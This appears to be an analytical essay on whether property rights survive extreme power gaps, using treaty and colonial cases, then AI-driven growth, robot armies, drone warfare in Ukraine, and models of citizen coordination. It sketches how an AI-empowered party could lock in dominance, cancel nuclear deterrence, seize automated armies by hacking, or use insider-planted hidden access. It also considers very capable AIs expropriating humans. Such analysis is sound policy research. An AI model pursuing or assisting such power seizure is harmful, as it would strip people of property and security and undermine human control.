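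Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, used a computer to compare the language of around 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911, and placed them on a scale from mild to harsh. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. The end of treaty-making in 1871 made little difference. Spirling concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, particular institutions do little for the weaker side. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise found that the government used its military superiority to lower the price of Indian land.

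The 1820s also fall within Anderson and McChesney's peaceful period, as expected from the second row of the table. A low number of battles is therefore poor evidence that property is safe.

Land transfers did not end with one sale. Nations became more likely to give up land once settlers had occupied the next county, even thinly, and some places went through five successive transfers. An owner faces similar repeated demands when each concession strengthens the other side. In 1851, more than a hundred nations in California signed eighteen treaties, giving up about 66 million acres and keeping 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations also lost the land they had meant to keep, without compensation. Senator John Weller of California said that miners would enter the reservations as soon as digging there became profitable, and that the whole army "could not expel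 the intruders".

Guive Assadi takes a more hopeful view in *The case for AI property rights*. He says that conquerors have seldom taken everything, that doing so was often against their own interest, and that the cases where it benefited them mostly involved peoples who shared no legal system. Four of the best-known encounters fit these claims to varying degrees.

### The Cherokee win in court

By 1830 the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper, courts and prosperous farms. About 16,000 of them lived in Georgia and the neighbouring states, compared with some 300,000 white people in Georgia alone. Treaties with the United States guaranteed their land. Georgia still extended its own laws over Cherokee country, where prospectors had found gold, and in 1830 Congress voted money to move eastern tribes across the Mississippi.

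The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) the Supreme Court declined to hear the case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. The next year, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court heard the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. It ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and that his conviction was void.

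After the Supreme Court ruled for the missionary Samuel Worcester in Worcester v. Georgia in 1832, Georgia kept him in prison for the rest of the year. President Andrew Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born", because the Court could not make Georgia obey. The state surveyed the Cherokee lands and gave them away to its citizens by lottery. In 1835 federal negotiators signed a removal treaty with a small Cherokee faction that had no authority to sell, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote over the protests of the elected chief, John Ross. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded up the people who had stayed. Several thousand died in the camps or on the way west; a common estimate is 4,000.

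The Cherokee received land in what is now Oklahoma and a promise of $5 million. About a thousand remained in North Carolina. Some of them had left the Cherokee Nation and held land under state law, and a white merchant whom the Cherokee had adopted bought more land for them in his own name. So the titles that survived best were ordinary ones under state law.

That detail supports Assadi's point about a shared legal system, but the rest of the story does not. No tribe had gone further than the Cherokee in adopting American law, and they won in the US Supreme Court, but they were still removed. Assadi treats their removal as Jackson's departure from the policy of Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land. But Jefferson also expected most of the land to change hands, and in 1802 his administration had promised Georgia to end Indian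 title within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms.

Assadi attributes the removal to racist ideology and to a shortage of police to keep white intruders out. The shortage seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because within a year of the Worcester decision Jackson asked Congress for authority to use troops in South Carolina, which was refusing to collect a federal tariff, and Congress gave it to him. Assadi may well be right that removal was bad for the country, since it gave other tribes less reason to trust an American offer. But a Georgian who won a Cherokee farm in the lottery did not bear the burden of the later wars. An expropriation can harm a nation and still go ahead because the people pressing for it keep the gains.

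### New Zealand under the treaty

When Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, Māori were the stronger side in New Zealand, with perhaps 80,000 people, many of them armed with muskets, to about 2,000 Europeans. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty, while the Māori text used a word closer to "governorship". Both texts guaranteed that Māori could keep their lands for as long as they wished. They could sell only to the Crown, the same restriction the American tribes faced.

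By the end of the 1850s there were about as many settlers as Māori. The Crown had bought most of the South Island, often for very little, but in the North Island many Māori had united behind their own king and were refusing to sell. In July 1863 the governor, Sir George Grey, sent an army into the Waikato, fertile land at the centre of the king's territory. At the peak, Britain had around 12,000 regulars in the country, besides colonial forces, against a few thousand Māori fighters who had to go home to plant and harvest. The weaker side could still do serious damage. At Gate Pā in April 1864, some 230 defenders in trenches repelled an assault by a force of about 1,700.

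In December 1863 New Zealand's colonial parliament, which had no Māori members, passed the New Zealand Settlements Act. The Act let the governor take land in any district where a considerable number of Māori had been "in rebellion". Owners who had stayed loyal also lost land and had to apply to a special court for compensation. Those whom the government called rebels could not get any. The government confiscated more than three million acres, about 1.2 million of them in the Waikato. It later returned or paid for a large part of this land, though often to different people or in different places.

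The government chose which land to take more by its value than by its owners' guilt. Ngāti Maniapoto, a tribe as committed to the war as any, lost very little land. Their hills to the south were harder to reach and worth less to farmers. The king and his followers withdrew there, and the government left the area mostly alone until the 1880s.

New Zealand illustrates Anderson and McChesney's argument about armies better than the American counts, because it is clearer who paid. British taxpayers paid most of the cost of the regular troops, while colonists expected to get the land. Officials in London complained and began withdrawing the regiments in the mid-1860s. The case also poses a problem for Assadi's argument. Māori were British subjects under the treaty, and for two decades they had traded with the settlers, supplied them with food and used their courts. Yet the colonial government confiscated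 their land, under a statute that included a compensation procedure. In 1995 the Crown apologised to the Waikato tribes and agreed to a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what the land was then worth.

### Tasmania

Tasmania is Assadi's most plausible example of a total expropriation that was profitable. The British arrived in 1803, when the Aboriginal population was probably several thousand. The number of colonists grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to more than 23,000 by 1830, and they filled the grasslands with sheep. In the fighting that followed, mostly between 1824 and 1831, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and by most estimates colonists killed at least 600 Aboriginal people. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but the men captured only two.

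Assadi claims that the Tasmanians had lost so much technology in their long isolation that they resembled people from half a million years ago, and that negotiation was impossible because they had no authorities to negotiate with. The comparison is far-fetched, since they were modern humans whose ancestors had reached the island some 40,000 years earlier. The claim about negotiation is also wrong. Arthur employed George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, to talk to the surviving bands, and between 1830 and 1834 Robinson persuaded most of them to leave their country. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they left under an agreement, in return for protection and believing that they could go back. A group of them described it the same way in an 1846 petition to Queen Victoria, which said that they had not been taken prisoner but "freely gave up our country" after defending it.

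Nobody kept the agreement. Robinson moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of respiratory disease. The government paid nothing for the land. Thousands of people today trace their descent from Aboriginal Tasmanians, including women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, contrary to Assadi's claim that the Tasmanians died out. Arthur came to think it "a fatal error" that the first settlers had made no treaty.

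In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan asks why a society should extend property rights to people who contribute nothing to it. He suggests that a Californian can imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but very capable AIs might not imagine themselves in ours. Assadi replies, in part, that weak groups can often make a fight expensive, as insurgents do. The Tasmanians frightened the colony so much that it spent heavily on the war and then negotiated. But the colonists wanted the Tasmanians' land and had no use for their labour, so they had little reason to keep a promise to the Tasmanians once the fighting stopped.

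Assadi infers from Tasmania that AIs would be more likely to expropriate people if a separate and very powerful society of AIs met ours suddenly, and less likely if AIs developed gradually inside mixed organisations of humans and AIs. New Zealand counts against the second claim, since the Waikato were expropriated after living alongside settlers for more than twenty years.

### India and its princes

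India is much better evidence for Assadi's view. For a century the conqueror there was the East India Company, which had shareholders in London and an army larger than Britain's own. By 1857 it had defeated every major Indian power. Yet when the British left in 1947, more than 550 princely states still covered about two fifths of the country, and their rulers had kept their palaces, estates and most of their revenues.

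The British could win battles in India, but they needed Indians to help govern it. In 1857 the East India Company had about 40,000 European soldiers and well over 200,000 Indian ones, and it relied on Indian clerks, bankers and landlords to collect its taxes. Indian princes who kept order at their own expense saved the Company trouble. They also gave up control of their foreign policy, and often paid tribute or the cost of a garrison.

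The British took more from India's princes when they thought they could do without them. From 1848 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise adopted sons. In 1856 he annexed Awadh, a large northern state, for misgovernment. The next year many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers mutinied, and much of Awadh joined them. In March 1858 Dalhousie's successor, Lord Canning, declared nearly all the land in Awadh confiscated. He then gave most of it back to the great landlords who submitted, because he needed them to pacify the countryside. In a proclamation that November, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and the annexations largely stopped.

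The rebellion won security for other princes, but its leaders did not live to benefit from it. The Company lost India to the Crown, but Parliament kept paying the Company's shareholders their dividend until 1874.

Ordinary cultivators gained less from British restraint, since the Company took a share of their harvest as tax. Even landlords kept their estates only if they paid the revenue they owed. Under the Bengal settlement of 1793, officials auctioned the land of anyone who fell behind, and many old families lost theirs within a generation. The princes lost their states after independence, when the new Indian government pressed them to join the union and sent troops into Hyderabad, whose ruler had refused. In exchange, the constitution guaranteed most of them an annual payment, which Parliament abolished by amendment in 1971.

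### Gold and oil

Lermen's example of the Aztecs, whose gold the Spanish took, is accurate but incomplete. Hernán Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards at first, and he took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of local allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, after a smallpox epidemic in the city. The Spanish then relied on local people for tribute and labour, so they let many villages keep their fields and many nobles keep their estates. Descendants of the emperor Moctezuma drew pensions until 1934. Spaniards acquired much more of the land later, as epidemics depopulated it.

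Venezuela shows that a stronger state can gain control of an asset without claiming to own it. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, and President Trump said the United States would run the country for the time being and bring in American oil companies. Later that month the US government began selling Venezuelan crude and holding the proceeds in accounts it controlled, while describing the money as Venezuela's. It chose the buyers, although Venezuela's constitution still assigned the oil in the ground to the republic.

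### Disease, settlers and labour

We cannot cleanly isolate the effect of superior force in these cases, because disease had already greatly weakened the Native societies in most of them. Kades cites estimates that the Native population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675, and that one smallpox epidemic reduced the Mohawk from about 8,100 to 2,000. He puts deaths from direct violence far lower, relying on a count of some 5,000 for the whole history of the United States. That count is much too low. The historian Benjamin Madley has documented more than 9,000 killings of Native people in California alone between 1846 and 1873, and Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, counts over 1,500 battles and skirmishes involving the army. Still, nobody doubts that disease killed many more people than weapons did. Without it, the settlers would have faced far larger nations,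 and land would have cost more.

The number of settlers mattered as much as their weapons. Georgia, New Zealand and Tasmania filled with families who wanted to farm and could vote or petition for more land. Kades thinks this explains why the Americans dispossessed Native people more completely than the Spanish did, despite committing fewer atrocities. The settlers' livestock and crops also drove out the game, so land near the frontier lost much of its value to the people who hunted there.

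The role of ideology is harder to judge. Many colonists believed that people who did not farm in the European way had no real claim to the land, and some of the generals on the Plains talked openly of extermination. If such beliefs caused the takings, a strong party without them might behave better. But Benson suspects that people often adopt beliefs that justify what already benefits them. The Cherokee case fits this view, since Georgia took their farms even though they farmed in the European way.

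The clearest difference between India and Tasmania is whether the conquerors needed the people they conquered. This may explain smaller contrasts too. The French came to the Great Lakes for furs, and Native trappers were much better at getting them. Kades suggests this is why the French had more peaceful relations with the tribes than the British, who wanted to clear the forest and plant crops.

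## How AI and robots could widen the gap in force

The East India Company could not hold India without Indian soldiers, so it had to leave many Indians with something worth defending. A state or company with an army of robots would not need such soldiers. To gain an extreme advantage in force, though, it would also have to get far ahead of its rivals and remove their remaining ability to hurt it. By late 2026 machines were doing much of the killing in Ukraine, but they had given neither side that kind of advantage.

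### An army that money can buy

A government that wants a bigger army today needs more people as well as more money, because extra weapons add little without soldiers to use them. Suppose two countries have the same output, but one has ten million people and the other has one million. If each can enlist 2% of its people, the first has an army of 200,000 and the second an army of 20,000. If robots do the fighting, the two countries can afford equal armies, and so can a company with the same income, even though it has no citizens.

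Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes an early attempt to fight with robots. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with machine guns mounted on ground robots and with several kinds of flying drone. The machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive line. No Ukrainians were on the battlefield, but the attack still needed soldiers to steer the machines from a distance. Severini points out that even inferior robots are worth having for a country short of soldiers and workers, such as Ukraine, whose enemy has more than three times its population.

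Robots also reduce the harm a side suffers when it fights. In the earlier bargaining example, even a hopelessly outmatched property owner could keep a lot if the challenger would suffer badly in winning. For most governments, soldiers' deaths and their families' anger are a large part of that harm. A government that would lose only machines can demand more, even if its chance of winning stays the same.

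Severini expects the firms that build the machines to gain the power that citizens lose. Ukraine and Russia have both worked hard to keep access to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. During the recent war between the United States and Iran, the Pentagon and SpaceX argued over which subscription tier should apply to the link that controls unmanned weapons, and the cost of each drone doubled. A government could nationalise such a firm, but Severini thinks this would destroy much of the firm's value, because its engineers could leave for a competitor. The argument is a good one as long as the firm depends on its engineers, but if AI did the engineering, a government that seized the models and data centres would have most of what it wanted.

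### How a one-year lead grows

If force can be bought, a party that outgrows everyone else can also outgun them. Under ordinary exponential growth, output rises by the same percentage every year, so a party that is ahead on the same growth path keeps the same percentage lead. If two economies both grow at 3% a year and one is a year ahead, it stays 3% larger.

A lead behaves very differently if the growth rate itself keeps rising, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, show with a toy example. Let output at time t, measured here in years, be

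E(t) = e^(t²)

An economy that is one year ahead on the same path has an output of e^((t+1)²). Dividing the leader's output by the follower's gives

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The table compares this with ordinary growth, using e^t so that both pairs start with the same gap.

| Year | Follower, e^(t²) | Leader, one year ahead | Leader ÷ follower | Leader ÷ follower if output is e^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
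| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 8.9 million | 1,097 | 2.7 |

The follower reaches the leader's current size a year later, so the ratio of their sizes is the factor by which the follower will grow in that year. A year's lead makes the leader 3% larger if the follower is about to grow by 3%, and 20 times as large if it is about to grow twentyfold. A shorter lead produces a much smaller gap. With a three-month lead, the ratio is about 1.8 after one year, 2.9 after two and 4.8 after three.

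If both sides spend the same share of output on force, these ratios can be used directly in the earlier contest function. With m at 1, a ratio of 20 gives the leader a 95% chance of winning a fight, and a ratio of 148 gives it 99%. With m at 4, even the starting ratio of 2.7 gives it 98%.

No economy has ever grown this fast. The follower's output rises by a factor of 20 in its second year and 148 in its third, whereas the world economy grows by about 3% a year. Such growth would also have to stop when the economy ran out of energy or land, if not sooner. If both economies had the same limit, the follower would reach it a year after the leader and the gap would vanish. The leader would therefore have a short time to make its lead permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up rare minerals and the best sites for generating power before others saw their importance, or put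 solar farms on the high seas, where ownership is unclear.

A gap can also open without any of this if one side's economy grows faster. American output grew at roughly 3% a year between 1950 and 2020. At half that rate, it would have been a little over a third of its actual size by 2020. But that difference took seventy years to build up, which gave other countries plenty of time to respond.

### The speed-up in AI research

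People who expect growth rates to keep rising usually argue that AI could do the research that improves AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how far this had gone at Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

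The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

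Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how well the training methods use that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, the methods improve faster by only the square root of that speed-up, so the work has to go four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps ten times.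 Anthropic's staff guess about twelve times.

Cotra warns that if this speedup compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate doesn't show whether it will compound. If the rate of progress doubles once and then holds steady, the gap between a leader and a follower widens once and then stops widening. The leader keeps pulling further ahead only if the rate keeps rising, as it does in the toy example. METR also measured performance on tests, mostly ones with clear answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect research to speed up most where reasoning and simulation are enough, and much less where it needs slow or expensive experiments. Research on many weapons needs such experiments.

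### Cancelling a deterrent

A party can be far richer than its rivals and still leave them alone because it fears retaliation. Nuclear deterrence is the clearest case. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear state with a truly effective missile defence could strike first without that fear. A rival that saw such a defence coming might attack before it was finished.

Suppose a prize is worth 100 to the stronger state, and its rival has 50 nuclear warheads, each able to do 100 worth of damage. A defence that stops 80% of them lets ten through, which do 1,000 worth of damage, so the attack is not worth making. But if the attacker first destroys 90% of the warheads on the ground or at sea, only five are left to launch, and the same defence lets one through. The damage is then about equal to the value of the prize. So an attacker with both abilities doesn't need either to be perfect. AI might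 improve both, by tracking submarines and mobile launchers and by guiding interceptors. But the attacker could not properly test either ability without a war, so it would be risking its own cities on estimates of how well they work.

AI could also make hacking decisive, which it has not been so far. A hacker who attacks a human army can jam its radios or steal its plans, but the soldiers stay on their own side. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that hacking an automated army could give the attacker control of it. If two sides have 90 robots each and one destroys 30 of the other's, it leads by 90 to 60. If it captures those 30 instead, it leads by 120 to 60. Insiders could exploit the same weakness, since someone at the company that builds the robots could leave a hidden way in.

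New weapons could also end the balance of force. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would take up less than the volume of a large aircraft hangar (160,000 cubic metres, at 16 cubic centimetres each). Their calculation doesn't address how such small drones would find billions of people or carry enough power to reach them.

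### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Nearly all the figures on robots in the war in Ukraine come from the Ukrainian side, which has reason to make the robots look good. ArmyInform, Ukraine's military news agency, reported in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) that attack drones had killed or wounded 302,000 Russians between the start of the year and late October, or about a thousand a day. One branch of Ukraine's military, the Unmanned Systems Forces, said it had hit more than 20,000 soldiers in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026).

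Human operators steer most of these drones. Because both armies jam the radio links, some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which limits their range. Severini writes that both sides have also used fully autonomous drones, and that these have killed people. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, choose and hit a target with no operator.

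Ground robots are spreading even faster, but mostly in support roles. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions from the army's combat software. These missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, doubling about every four months. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, reports that supply and evacuation make up about 19 in 20 tasks in the units that use robots most. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that when Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines this autumn with no soldiers alongside, Russian drones stopped them.

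Russia uses ground robots, although Severini thought it might not bother with more advanced robot soldiers because it has so many men to draw on. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022. The two counts may define a hit differently, but the discrepancy also shows how rough all these numbers are.

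Weather can still make a drone force less effective. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 Russian troops on 13 November, when the Russians attacked in fog, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). Defences against drones are also improving. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's new jet-powered drones, though he called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

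### Machines that can do a person's job

A drone can kill someone in a house, but it can't evict the family, search the rooms or repair the roof. A ruler who wanted to do without people altogether would need machines to do that kind of work and to work in weapons factories. Humanoid robots matter for this reason, even though few armies want them at the front.

Robots improved quickly in 2026. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced its newest model for controlling them (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order for assembly, succeeding 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*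 (2026).

General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots. Earlier in 2026, researchers at Anthropic had found that such models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested nine models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. All the models could walk the robot to a goal. But the nine models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into a washing machine.

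Physical robots are harder to control than simulated ones, though the trend looks similar. In tests by the robotics company XDOF, GPT-6.2 Astra operated two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for an earlier version two months before, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, measures progress by the odds that the best system beats a fixed older one. Its *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that those odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold over the whole previous year. The company adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

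There are also very few of these robots. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and another firm forecast 62,500 within China in 2026, according to 中财网's *GPT-6 Astra具身能力突破 加速人形机器人量产落地* (2026). The American armed forces alone have about 1.3 million people on active duty.

### What would give way first

The time it takes to build factories is the best reason to think that growth will not become as fast as in the toy example. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first large plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Power stations and transmission lines can take as long. In the toy example, the leader is already twenty times larger after one year, when a chip plant begun at the start would still be under construction. A lead in software can be used for hacking immediately,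 but using it to build an army requires manufacturing the machines first. Robots that build factories could shorten the wait. If growth did become very fast, they would presumably have done so already, and slow construction would no longer protect the weaker side.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably be the first of these other protections to fail. In 2026 the best of them were some months behind the leading private models, close enough to spread much of the capability widely. But a fixed delay leaves followers further behind as growth speeds up. On the toy path, a six-month delay leaves the follower behind by a factor of 3.5 after one year and 9.5 after two. The developers could also stop releasing their best work. And someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it and factories to turn its designs into weapons, and the leader would be pulling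 away in both.

Rival companies and governments should hold out longer, because they have their own chips and factories and some are only a little behind. They can also catch up by stealing secrets, hiring one another's staff and buying from the same suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier in late 2026. If they stayed within a few weeks of one another, even very fast growth would leave none of them far ahead. But this competition does little to protect anyone outside the leading group, whose members might prefer to divide the gains rather than fight over them.

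Cheap drones are the best current evidence that a weaker army can hurt a stronger one. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses on 8 November at 2,980, a daily record, and Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging*, writes that October had been the worst month of the full-scale war. Yet Russia kept attacking, because losses restrain a government only to the extent that it cares about them, and it would care less about losing robots. The low cost of drones also helps whoever has the most factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it costs much less to build and operate a swarm of drones than to protect against one. That lets a small country strike back, but a country with twenty times the output could send twenty drones for each one sent against it. Ukraine has also had a great deal of foreign money and equipment, which a party could not count on if its opponent were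 stronger than everyone else.

Nuclear deterrence would probably last longest, because it doesn't require a country to keep up with its rivals. Ten warheads that get through do the same damage to a country whether it is twice as rich as its rival or 150 times as rich. But deterrence could fail suddenly once somebody believed they could destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's warheads, and the period leading up to that would also be dangerous. Deterrence also protects states only from other states, so Britain's nuclear submarines cannot stop a British government from taking its citizens' homes.

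## How citizens restrain a ruler by acting together

No single household in Britain could stop the government from taking its home, but a government that tried to take everyone's home would probably fall if millions of people resisted together. Acting together is hard because someone who resists alone gets hurt and changes nothing, and a careful ruler takes from some people while paying others to stay out of it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens and asks when it would be in a ruler's own interest to obey limits that nobody above him enforces.

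### A ruler and two groups

The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. In each round the ruler can respect everyone's rights, take from one group, or take from both. Each group then decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. A group that resists loses something whether or not the resistance works, and it works only if both groups join in.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assigned payoffs to the model so that people could play it in a laboratory. When the ruler takes a group's property, the group loses 6 but the ruler gains only 3, because half of the property is wasted. A ruler who takes from one group gives 1 of his 3 to the other group to buy its support. A group that resists loses 1. The table shows each party's gain or loss compared with a round in which the ruler respects everyone's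 rights. It assumes that a ruler who meets joint resistance loses power, which lowers his payoff by 6.

| What the ruler does | Who resists | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects all rights | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes from both | Nobody | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Takes from both | A only | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| Takes from both | A and B | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | Nobody | +2 | −6 | +1 |
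| Takes from A, pays B | A only | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | B only | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Takes from A, pays B | A and B | −6 | −1 | −1 |

If the ruler and the two groups play only once, neither group's rights are safe. When the ruler takes from A, B gains 1 by staying out and loses 1 by joining A. A expects B to stay out, so it submits, and the ruler gains 2. He can even take from both groups if each expects the other to submit.

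Over many rounds B has a reason to help, because it may need A's help later. Weingast shows that rights can hold if each group resists every violation, whoever the victim is, for as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever stays out, cooperation ends and the ruler takes from both from then on. Let δ be the weight that B gives to each round compared with the one before it. When the ruler takes from A, B's two choices are worth

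staying out: 1 − 6δ/(1 − δ)

resisting: −1

The fraction adds up a loss of 6 in every later round. Resisting is better for B if δ is greater than 1/4, meaning that B cares about the next round more than a quarter as much as this one. The ruler expects both groups to resist and therefore leaves them alone, so neither suffers the loss that resisting would bring.

But the same two groups, however patient, can get stuck in another stable outcome, in which the ruler takes from A in every round and B never resists. A would only lose more by resisting alone, B would give up its payment for nothing if it resisted without A, and the ruler has no reason to stop.

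Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also make B afraid to help, by threatening to make it the next victim if it resists on A's behalf. Even if B hates what the ruler is doing, it may then stay out because it cannot be sure that A would help it in return. When people played the game repeatedly but could not talk, the leaders still divided them in this way at least half the time.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

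The two groups also have to agree on which acts to resist. A landowner may regard a new tax as theft while a merchant thinks it fair. If they would resist different things, the ruler can choose acts that only one of them would resist. A constitution can supply a focal point. If it forbids the king to tax without a vote of parliament, both groups can treat an unauthorised tax as the signal to resist, and each knows that the other has read the same rule. A constitution doesn't help people who don't expect one another to act on it, which is one reason why copying a successful country's constitution often disappoints. Officials who receive an illegal order also need to coordinate, and Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that well-known human rights laws can help them predict what their colleagues will do.

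*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) goes further and takes the government out of the model. Ordinary people do all the enforcing, by refusing to deal with wrongdoers or by ruining their reputations. Suppose a village baker sells underweight loaves. He can survive losing one customer but not all of them. If each customer has their own idea of what counts as cheating, they will leave at different times, and the baker can stay in business. They need some person or body whose rulings they all use to decide whom to punish.

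Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, call this a classification institution. In their model it can coordinate people only if its rulings are public, clear, stable and general. Fuller required much the same qualities of law, but as principles that officials ought to follow. In this model they are practical requirements, because people who cannot predict how others will read a rule won't risk acting on it. Ancient Athens had law of this kind without a specialised agency to enforce it, and Hadfield and Weingast also cite medieval Iceland and gold-rush California.

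The California example overstates how well the codes protected people, since American miners upheld them for one another while driving out the Chinese. The baker would not care about a boycott if he no longer depended on his customers for income.

### Whigs and Tories against James II

Weingast applies the model to England under the Stuart kings, who had a long record of taking property. In 1627 Charles I jailed gentlemen who refused to lend him money. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying about £1.3 million that he owed to London's goldsmith-bankers. By 1680 the political class had split into Whigs, who wanted to bar the king's Catholic brother James from the throne, and Tories, who defended his right to it.

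Charles took advantage of the split. He dismissed Parliament in 1681 and never called another, and his lawyers challenged the charters of London and other towns so that the Crown could decide who ran them. Tories took many of the offices that Whigs lost, which in the game corresponds to the king taking from A and giving to B.

James came to the throne in 1685 and soon turned on the Tories, the party that had put him there. He gave Catholics commands in the army in defiance of the law, and he dismissed Tory magistrates who would not help him change it. In 1687 his commissioners expelled 25 fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford, for refusing to accept his choice of president. English law treated a fellowship as a freehold, like a piece of land, so the expulsions alarmed property owners who cared nothing for college politics. In June 1688 the queen had a son, so a Catholic would probably succeed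 James. That month seven prominent men from both parties invited William of Orange, James's Dutch son-in-law, to intervene. William landed in November with about 15,000 troops. Many of James's officers deserted him, and in December he fled to France.

The Bill of Rights of 1689 then barred the king from suspending laws, raising money or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. The Whigs and Tories still disagreed about a great deal, but they now had a common list of acts to resist. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, uses 1688 as a main example in arguing that constitutions often come out of crises.

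The sequence of events fits the model well, and an earlier revolt also supports it. In 1685 the Duke of Monmouth, a Protestant son of Charles II, led a rising in the west of England. Hardly any of the gentry joined, James's army crushed it, and his judges had about 300 people executed. But in 1688 English citizens had the help of William's professional army, and the two parties probably would not have dared to act without it.

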